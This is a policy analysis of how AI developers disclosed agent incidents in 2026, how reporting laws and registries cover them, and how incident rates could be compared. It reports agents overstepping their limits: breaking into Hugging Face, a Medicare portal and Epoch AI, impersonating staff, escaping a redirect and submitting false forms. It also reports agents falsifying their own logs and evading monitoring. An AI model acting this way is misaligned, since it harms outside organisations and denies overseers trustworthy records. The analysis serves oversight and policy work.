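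Singapore's proposal left open who would run the pilot. At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron announced that governments, AI companies and researchers had committed to better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the resulting Paris Call. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

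### A standards body run by the leading developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed the collaboration on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

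SAFA would support outside testing of new models, set standards for auditors, and decide how companies should report safety incidents. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*, a Turkish account of the plan, adds that SAFA might define which incidents count as serious and what information companies should share about them. Shared definitions would help any registry, including SAFE. However, SAFA could set reporting rules without collecting the reports, and the companies have not announced that it would keep a database or compare its members.

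SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels can't easily stay in business, but an AI developer that left SAFA would face no such penalty unless customers, insurers or the government began to insist on membership. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies at first wanted federal oversight.

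SAFA might also begin without some important developers. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be part of its first round of evaluations, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. He thinks each company should be responsible for making its own products safe, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A company with that view could still share a jailbreak, but it would be harder for it to accept a standard written by its rivals.

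### Antitrust law

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that harm competition, such as agreements to fix prices or limit what they sell. It could affect a safety registry because the members are competitors and some of the information they share is commercially valuable.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out.

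Ordinary safety warnings probably don't need an antitrust waiver. The Forum's members have shared vulnerabilities without one, and in 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A competitor can learn little about a company's prices or plans from the technical details of an attack.

An outcome registry would need more care, because it would have to collect the number of agent sessions each developer ran, and those figures reveal how well the developer's products are selling. An independent operator could collect the figures and return only the rates, so that no developer saw another's session counts. If the registry had half a dozen members, the operator would also have to make sure that nobody could work out a rival's figures from the averages.

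The greatest legal risk arises when members act on the information together. If registry reports show that a certain kind of agent keeps breaking into other companies' systems, each developer can decide to delay its own version, but if they all agree to delay, they are also agreeing to limit what customers can buy. Amodei has a reasonable argument for allowing some such agreements, since a developer that delays alone may lose business to a less careful rival. Ferguson's worry is also reasonable, because the same agreement could protect the leading companies from a newcomer with a safer or cheaper product.

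Antitrust concerns could also complicate the rule that only contributors may read a registry's reports. If the leading developers control admission, a small competitor might complain that they are withholding warnings it needs to make its product safe. Admitting everyone on the same terms would weaken that complaint. The registry could also release urgent warnings to everyone and reserve its detailed analysis for contributors.

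### How the schemes compare

SAFE and Singapore's pilot would do the most to collect near misses. None of the schemes has announced that it will collect denominators, so as they stand they could spread warnings but could not compare developers' incident rates. Some companies may already have the denominators. Uber, for example, monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day with software it gave to the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to SiliconANGLE.

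| Scheme | Near misses | Denominators | Peer comparison | Independent operator | Legal protection | Conditional access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Not a named category | None announced | None announced | No, an industry body | Contract between members; no announced immunity from outsiders | Members only |
| SAFE (proposed) | Yes, some | None announced | None announced | Intended | No safe harbour | No, it plans to publish guidance |
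| MITRE initiative | Not a stated focus | None announced | None announced | Yes | Removes identifying details | Partly; considers submitters for membership |
| Singapore's pilot (proposed) | Yes | None announced | None announced | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| SAFA (planned) | Undecided | None announced | None announced | No, developers are setting it up | None announced | Undecided |
| News databases | Rarely | No | No | Yes | Not needed for published news | No, open to everyone |

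## What AI developers disclosed in 2026, and what the law required

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which their AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half of the cases affected an outside organisation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company executive. American law probably required few of these disclosures. The companies often took weeks or months to notice what their agents had done, and some cases became public only because a victim, a government or a journalist revealed them.

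### When developers knew and when they told others

The table gives the main dates for nine cases, all in 2026. A dash marks an uncertain date.

| Developer and affected party | Incident | Developer identified it | Affected party told | Made public | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
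| OpenAI, German website | May | – | – | September | Reuters |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, US State Department | May and August | – | By October | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |
| Meta, outside systems | – | – | – | Soon after 21 July | Meta |
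| Google, outside system | May | – | – | About September | – |
| Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI | October | – | – | 13 November | Both, on the same day |

Hugging Face stopped the July attack itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had exposed any of its data, not yet knowing that its own agents were the attackers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert on 19 July led its staff to a store of stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys. When they contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials on 20 July, the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July.

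OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving one another messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but decided they did not need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the system that supplied software to the tests. Staff shut the system down, reported the flaw to its maker on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again a day later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

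The Medicare case took much longer to come out. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed past agent activity and discovered the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal.

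OpenAI therefore took 84 days to tell the agency, including at least 29 days after its security team recorded the breach.

The email went to a public address for security tips. The agency opened it a day and a half later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 23 September.

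A week earlier, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misalignment, or AI behaviour that developers did not intend. None of the six incident reports published with it appeared to cover Medicare, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on a "slow track". This is a reasonable precaution if the third party still has a security hole to fix, since a public account could help other attackers. But it doesn't justify a delay in telling the third party privately.

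On 30 July, Anthropic made its first major disclosure, that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In October it disclosed more cases, described in Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. In another, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic did not notice for 72 days and told the police in early October.

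Soon after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said its models had also broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. Journalists disclosed the German case in September, when Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a website, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

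### Slow detection, reluctance and outside pressure

Slow detection accounts for most of the delay in the Philadelphia case and probably in the Medicare case. A promise of confidentiality would not have helped with this, because a company can't report what it has not noticed. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff did see the unusual activity but failed to recognise how serious it was, much as hospital staff often fail to recognise harm as something they should report.

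OpenAI's delay of at least 29 days between recording the Medicare breach and sending its email is harder to excuse. The company was searching 50 petabytes of data and may have wanted to be sure before alarming a government. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said some governments want a deep analysis first while others want to know at once. He also admitted that OpenAI should have been much faster. When Singapore asked for immediate notice of future incidents, he promised to alert those affected once OpenAI was confident something had happened, but did not commit to a deadline.

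OpenAI moved much faster with Hugging Face, which already knew about the attack, than with the Australian agency, which had apparently noticed nothing. It told Hugging Face on the day it realized it was connected to the attack, and published its disclosure the next day. By then Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation, so OpenAI was unlikely to stay anonymous for long.

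This contrast suggests that the risk of exposure speeds up disclosure, but two cases at one company can't establish that. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police within about two weeks of finding the false tip. But Albanese had just publicly criticised OpenAI's delay, so Anthropic may have felt a different kind of pressure.

The order of events also suggests that outside pressure led to the disclosures. Hugging Face made its announcement before OpenAI gave its first account, and OpenAI then found the Medicare breach while reviewing its past activity. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases within days or weeks of OpenAI's account. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information about any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI published one ten months later, after its worst publicity on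 the subject. Better detection tools and more capable agents may also have contributed to the rise in disclosures.

The published cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample. TechRadar puts the number of incidents at over 80, counting both documented cases and the companies' own reports. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving their agents. That figure isn't comparable with the 30 public accounts, because one account can cover many events and many of the incidents under investigation may be trivial. But it shows how many incidents the companies have to choose from when they publish. Incidents that affect outsiders are also more likely to become public, so internal ones probably make up a larger share of all incidents than of the published cases.

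### When both sides can publish

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave several agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. They searched for hidden pages, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked this out and returned to the real one twice.

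Trajectory and Epoch both published reports on 13 November, although no regulator required them to. Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch called for testers to get consent beforehand, monitor their tests as they run and report fully afterwards. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each side stayed honest because it was certain the other would publish.

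Suppose that publishing an embarrassing account does a company 2 units of harm. Staying silent does no harm if the other side is also silent, but it does 10 units of harm if the other side publishes and makes the company look evasive. The company is better off publishing if it thinks the other side is more than 20% likely to publish. Trajectory could reasonably have put the chance much higher, since Epoch could find the agents' visits in its own website's records. OpenAI could have put the chance that the Australian agency would publish close to zero until it sent its email.

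Neely is inferring the organisations' motives, and both also stood to gain a reputation for openness. Trajectory sells tests of how AI systems misbehave, so a frank report may also have been good advertising. Still, the case supports letting victims as well as developers report to a registry, as the proposed SAFE scheme would. Victim reports would put little pressure on a developer whose agents leave no trace the victim can find, or whose incidents stay within its own systems.

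### What California requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations can cost a large developer up to $1 million each, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

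- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

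On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how he could reach this conclusion. The first three categories of reportable incident require kinds of actual harm that nobody suffered in the attack. The fourth has several conditions, and the attack would have had to meet all of them to be reportable.

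Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably happened outside a test designed to elicit deception, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and did not intend its agents to attack a real company. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI. After the hearing, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthened the evidence of deception. The last condition, a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, is the hardest to meet. Agents are more dangerous if they can break into a well-defended company by themselves, but whether that raises the risk materially is a matter of judgement.

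Snow's reading is defensible, but it exposes a weakness in the law. A developer must judge how much an incident reveals about catastrophic risk before it knows whether it has to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that the authorities need reports to make that kind of assessment.

Even if the law had covered the attack, the public might have learned little from the report. The law requires developers to provide not much more than the date and a brief summary. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, though the legislature and governor can receive them, possibly with redactions. Confidentiality also makes compliance hard to judge. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

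The law also requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. But a summary of expected risks might omit an incident that has already happened.

### New York, the European Union and older laws

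New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could not have applied to the incidents of summer 2026. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. A company could therefore be subject to all three laws and still not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face to any of these states.

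The European Union casts a wider net. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report:

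- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The attack on Hugging Face fits the second category much better than it fits anything in California's law, and OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The AI Act requires officials to protect confidential business information. It also allows them to share information with countries outside the EU that sign confidentiality agreements, so American regulators could in principle learn from EU officials about an incident in San Francisco.

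Older American laws fill few of the gaps. CNA explains that publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed during these incidents. Every state also requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached personal data in the Medicare portal. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public.

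### The federal process

The White House set up a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, using the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, a few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. According to Hoefer, the process was also to cover jailbreaks.

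Only weeks before the force made its demand, which sounds compulsory, CNA had reported that no federal law generally required such reports. Developers still have reasons to comply, since they want federal contracts and would like to avoid stricter laws. If they do, their reporting will resemble nuclear companies' membership in INPO, which no statute required but few could refuse. However, the reports will go to the government itself, whereas NASA took over aviation reports because pilots did not trust their regulator with them.

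On 16 October the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. A control near miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders among the examples.

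This definition avoids most of the difficulty with California's because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt or the developer to estimate the risk of catastrophe. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, the visa applications and the false police tip, and probably also the activity that OpenAI's staff noticed in May, weeks before the attack.

It leaves out actions that an attacker caused, such as following hidden instructions on a web page. In the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, by contrast, every example of a vulnerability involves an attacker. A developer that followed both would share most of what other developers need to know, but the two sets of information would go to different recipients.

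The practices ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that agents can't alter, look for root causes and check their controls before restarting. They also ask companies to share control incidents and near misses with the federal agencies and, where appropriate, to publish details as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The TechRadar article objects that the document is written for developers and offers little to the organisations that their agents attack. It advises those organisations to keep their own records of what agents do on their systems. Records kept out of the agents' reach would also help a registry, because the agents couldn't falsify them.

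NIST also plans to study what information AI incident reports need and to set up a group where organisations can share lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This could be the start of a registry, though NIST has not described it as one.

### The case for compulsory reporting and investigation

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argues that governments should not rely on developers to volunteer this information. Its September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules about which records developers must keep, and follow-up to ensure that developers fix the problem and other companies hear the lessons. It suggests trying out safe harbours for companies that report early,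 to encourage candour.

The events at OpenAI before July support including internal incidents in incident reporting. Agents broke out of their limits several times before they attacked Hugging Face, and California's law covered none of this. A legal duty to report might still have worked too slowly. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 30 June under a 72-hour deadline, but under a 15-day deadline it would have been due on 12 July, the day after agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A report on the May activity would have been due by 10 June even under the 15-day deadline, but the staff who saw the activity would have had to recognise it as reportable, and the official who received the report would have had to understand it and persuade OpenAI to act within a month.

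In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But a report to California would not necessarily have reached the Australian government. None of the state duties described here replaces a duty to tell the victim directly, which is what the government mainly complained about.

The case for independent investigation is stronger. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack, and they produced a 91-page report. But OpenAI set limits on the study, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, according to Mission Local. Mission Local reports that the review covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging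 Face* (2026) gives only 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the warnings in May.

OpenAI partly fills this gap in its report, where it describes those warnings and concedes that some could have prompted an earlier response. A company determined to hide its mistakes would have disclosed less. But OpenAI doesn't explain in any depth why managers let the tests continue, which an investigator whom the company could not restrict would have asked about.

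Some politicians have moved closer to GovAI's position. On 18 September, Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend improvements to California's AI safety laws within two months. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would impose reporting duties on any developer that trains a model using enough computing power, whatever the developer's revenue, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

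### Would legal duties reduce sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if sharing exposes them to reporting duties, as the models of costly disclosure predict. Hoefer writes that a good incident report records what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is the information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

The events of 2026 do not test this prediction directly, because no government attached a new duty to an existing sharing scheme. They do show that disclosure brought official scrutiny. After OpenAI published its account, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded the company's records. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to disclose incidents into the autumn, though legal risk may have affected which incidents they chose and how they described them. Public statements reveal little about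 what the companies told one another in private.

Arnold and Llerena argue that a voluntary system discourages disclosure, since companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Requiring every company to report would reduce this disincentive. It would also do more than a voluntary scheme to reach the companies that least want to report, provided that someone could detect when they failed to do so.

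Whether a reporting duty discourages developers from sharing or assessing incidents depends largely on what triggers it. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has entered a supplier's server. If the law requires a report on any such intrusion, the developer must report it whether or not it warns its rivals. If the law covers only incidents that the developer has shared or formally assessed, the developer can avoid the duty by doing neither. Lawmakers can largely avoid the Forum's problem by making the incident itself trigger the duty.

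If California's reporting threshold is vague, a developer that honestly believes an incident falls below it might still hesitate to describe the incident to rivals, because the description could later become evidence that the developer should have reported it. A narrow but unclear law could so discourage private warnings while producing few official reports. The Forum and GovAI could both support a clearer list of reportable events, combined with legal protection for what companies tell one another.

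They would still disagree about near misses, which the Forum wants to leave to voluntary channels. Aviation collects voluntary reports of near misses through ASRS, but pilots file them partly because doing so can save them from a penalty. AI developers have no equivalent incentive. Until a government offers one, a developer that catches its agent just before it leaves the test environment has little to gain by reporting the incident outside the company.

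## Whether AI developers' safety data can be compared

Even if AI developers reported every incident they found, the totals would not show whose systems were safest. For a fair comparison, developers would also have to define incidents the same way and put similar effort into looking for them, and the totals would have to be adjusted for how much work each developer's systems did and how risky that work was. Serious incidents are so rare, and the leading developers so few, that even good data would often leave the developers' ranking uncertain.

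### What counts as an incident

Suppose that in one month, two developers each have 4 incidents in which an agent caused harm, 16 in which an agent exceeded its permissions without causing harm, and 80 near misses. If one developer counts only the incidents that caused harm and the other counts all three types, the first will report 4 and the second will report 100.

An ambiguous checkbox caused an error of this kind in 2025. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, collects companies' reports of child sexual abuse material on a form with one box labelled "Generative AI". In the first half of 2025, it received 380,000 AI-related reports from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI, the second-highest total. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon had scanned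 its training data for copies of known images and had set the scan to flag even doubtful matches, so many of the reports seem to have been false alarms. Readers could easily have concluded instead that Amazon's AI was producing five times as much of this material as OpenAI's. The misunderstanding lasted about six months, until journalists investigated.

A registry could avoid some of this confusion by having its own analysts classify every report. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted them had labelled only about 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Central classification takes staff time, and it works only if reports contain enough detail. Amazon's reports did not include the reported files. An Amazon spokesperson said its scans could not provide as much detail as tools that consumers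 use, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

Researchers who design reporting systems for AI also define incidents differently. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025. They count near misses as incidents, whereas *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real event that resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. If a human approver stops an agent just before it deletes a database, Wei and Heim would count the event as an incident, but under the *FLARE-AI* definition it may only reveal a flaw, unless the agent had already broken a policy.

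### What the design studies tested

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that a designer has to make:

- whether the system is for learning or accountability;
- who submits and receives reports;
- whether it covers safety, security or rights;
- how close to harm an event must come;
- whether the law compels reporting;
- who knows the reporter's identity;
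- what the recipient does with a report.

None of these seven choices concerns how much the systems were used, so a designer who settled all of them still could not calculate an incident rate.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, covers a similar list, along with deadlines, penalties and protections for reporters. It recommends compulsory reporting of narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reporting of lesser ones. The figures for severe events would then be the most consistent, but also the hardest to compare, because those events are the rarest. Both studies drew on existing research and other industries' experience rather than on trials with AI developers.

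The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* sets out a format that countries can share while keeping their own policies. The OECD studied four sources, including the AI Incident Database and its own portal on product recalls. It found 88 criteria for describing an AI system or incident, then cut them to 29 after feedback from policymakers and experts. Only seven are mandatory, so a registry that used the format could rely on every member to report those seven but might have gaps in the other 22.

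The OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* points out that the form also lacks fields for how an attacker exploited a weakness. Suppose one developer's agent deletes files because it misread an instruction, and another's does so because an attacker hid an instruction on a web page. The developers' forms might look much the same, although the two problems need different fixes. The article suggests adding special fields for security incidents or handling those incidents separately.

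Longpre and colleagues did the most practical testing. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most forms collected the name of the AI model but not its version or how the user had accessed it, although developers said they needed both details to fix problems. Between June and August 2025, the researchers showed prototypes of a new form to 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and consulted them about it. Security researchers also tested the form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

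This tested whether outsiders could describe flaws in a way that developers could use, but not whether two developers would classify their own incidents the same way. A registry could test that with little effort by giving staff at each company the same 50 invented cases and comparing their answers, so nobody would have to reveal a real incident. Agreement would probably be higher on written cases than on messy logs, but poor agreement on the written cases would be a good reason to rewrite the definitions before collecting any data.

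### Choosing a denominator

Suppose two developers agree on definitions and each has 30 incidents in a month. Developer A's customers mostly use its agents for six-minute jobs, while Developer B's agents typically work for two hours at a time. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file or running a program.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 2 million |
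| Hours of agent activity | 1 million | 4 million |
| Tool calls | 50 million | 200 million |
| Incidents per million sessions | 3 | 15 |
| Incidents per million hours | 30 | 7.5 |
| Incidents per million tool calls | 0.6 | 0.15 |

B looks five times as dangerous per session but four times as safe per hour or per tool call. The best denominator depends on the hazard. Tool calls make sense if each action carries the danger, but sessions may be better if an agent receives a dangerous password once at the start of a job. Tool-call counts are easy to manipulate, because a developer that combines five small calls into one reduces its denominator without changing what its agents do.

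AI use can be measured in many ways. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, compared incidents across the industry with numbers of users, spending, and tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. It found that usage was rising substantially faster than incidents. But its incident index is very noisy because it mixed actual harms with misuse that companies had thwarted and allegations in lawsuits. Spending would be a particularly poor basis for comparing developers. If a developer halves its prices and handles twice as many sessions, its revenue stays the same, so its incidents per dollar double even if each session is as safe as before.

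Many of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 happened during training or testing, not in customers' sessions. Dividing these incidents by the number of customer sessions would make a developer's tests look safer whenever customers used its products more. A registry would need separate denominators for internal and external use.

A registry would also have to decide whether to count agents, actions or events. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) treats unauthorised behaviour by a coordinated group of agents as one incident, so the attack on Hugging Face counts once, although about 700 agents took part. That is reasonable for a list of events, but the incident rate would be far too low if the denominator counted each of those agents' sessions separately. The unit also matters in tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, in which agents built on models from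 Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That result could be reported as 16 unsanctioned actions per 100 runs, or as 8% of runs having at least one.

A registry could collect several denominators and decide which to use for each hazard before anyone sees the results. Developers would have to log more and hand over sensitive business figures. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes one way to limit who sees those figures. Developers would share incidents and near misses with governments, independent experts and one another, but would give usage statistics only to governments. Officials could then calculate rates, but developers could not compare themselves with one another unless officials shared the results.

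### Adjusting for tasks and permissions

A developer whose agents can only read files will have fewer serious incidents than one whose agents can change live systems. In this invented example, each developer runs 10 million sessions:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only sessions | 9 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million read-only sessions | 2 | 1 |
| Sessions with permission to make changes | 1 million | 9 million |
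| Incidents per million of these sessions | 20 | 15 |
| Total incidents | 38 | 136 |
| Overall rate per million sessions | 3.8 | 13.6 |

B's overall rate is more than three times A's, but B's agents are safer at both kinds of work. One solution is to apply both developers' rates to the same mix of sessions. If half of those sessions were read-only, A would have 11 incidents per million and B would have 8. The observed-to-expected ratio that surgical registries use makes a similar correction.

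The analogy with surgery fails because developers help decide what their agents may do. Suppose 4 million of B's 9 million riskier sessions didn't need permission to make changes. If B restricted them to reading, and they became as safe as its other read-only sessions, it would prevent 56 of its 136 incidents. Its adjusted rate would still be 8, because its rate for each kind of session wouldn't change. A rate adjusted for permissions therefore wouldn't show the benefit of restricting them, which is one of the most useful things a developer can do.

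A better adjustment would account for the task a customer requested but not for unnecessary access that the developer granted. Someone would have to judge what access each task required, and customers sometimes set the permissions themselves. A simpler option is to show adjusted and unadjusted rates together, so that a developer can't use a good adjusted rate to excuse careless permissions.

Adjustment also requires many incidents. Surgical registries can estimate how much each illness adds to a patient's risk because they have records of many thousands of complications. A registry with 40 serious AI incidents a year couldn't reliably separate the effects of the task, the permissions, the available tools and the amount of human supervision. By the time it had enough incidents, developers would probably have replaced the models involved.

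### Equal effort in looking for incidents

Developers that search more thoroughly for incidents find more of them. Suppose developers A and B each run a million sessions, and A has 20 incidents while B has 60. A reviews every session, B reviews a random fifth, and each recognises 90% of the incidents in the sessions it reviews. A therefore finds 18 incidents and B finds about 11, so B appears safer although it had three times as many incidents.

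The operator can correct this if it knows how much each developer reviewed and how good its reviewers were:

11 / (0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 61.

Developers' coverage varies in practice. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its cases, and that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. The correction above works only for a random sample. If B's software selects the sessions that look most suspicious, they will contain more incidents than average, and dividing the count by a fifth will overstate B's total.

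To measure how well reviewers find incidents, the operator could plant invented ones in copies of each developer's logs. If developer A's reviewers find 90 of 100 and developer B's find 60, the operator knows roughly how much to adjust each developer's figure. Planted incidents might be easier to spot than real ones, especially if a new kind of failure looks like ordinary work. The operator could instead have the same outside team review sessions from every developer, which would make the review effort more equal but expose customers' data to more people.

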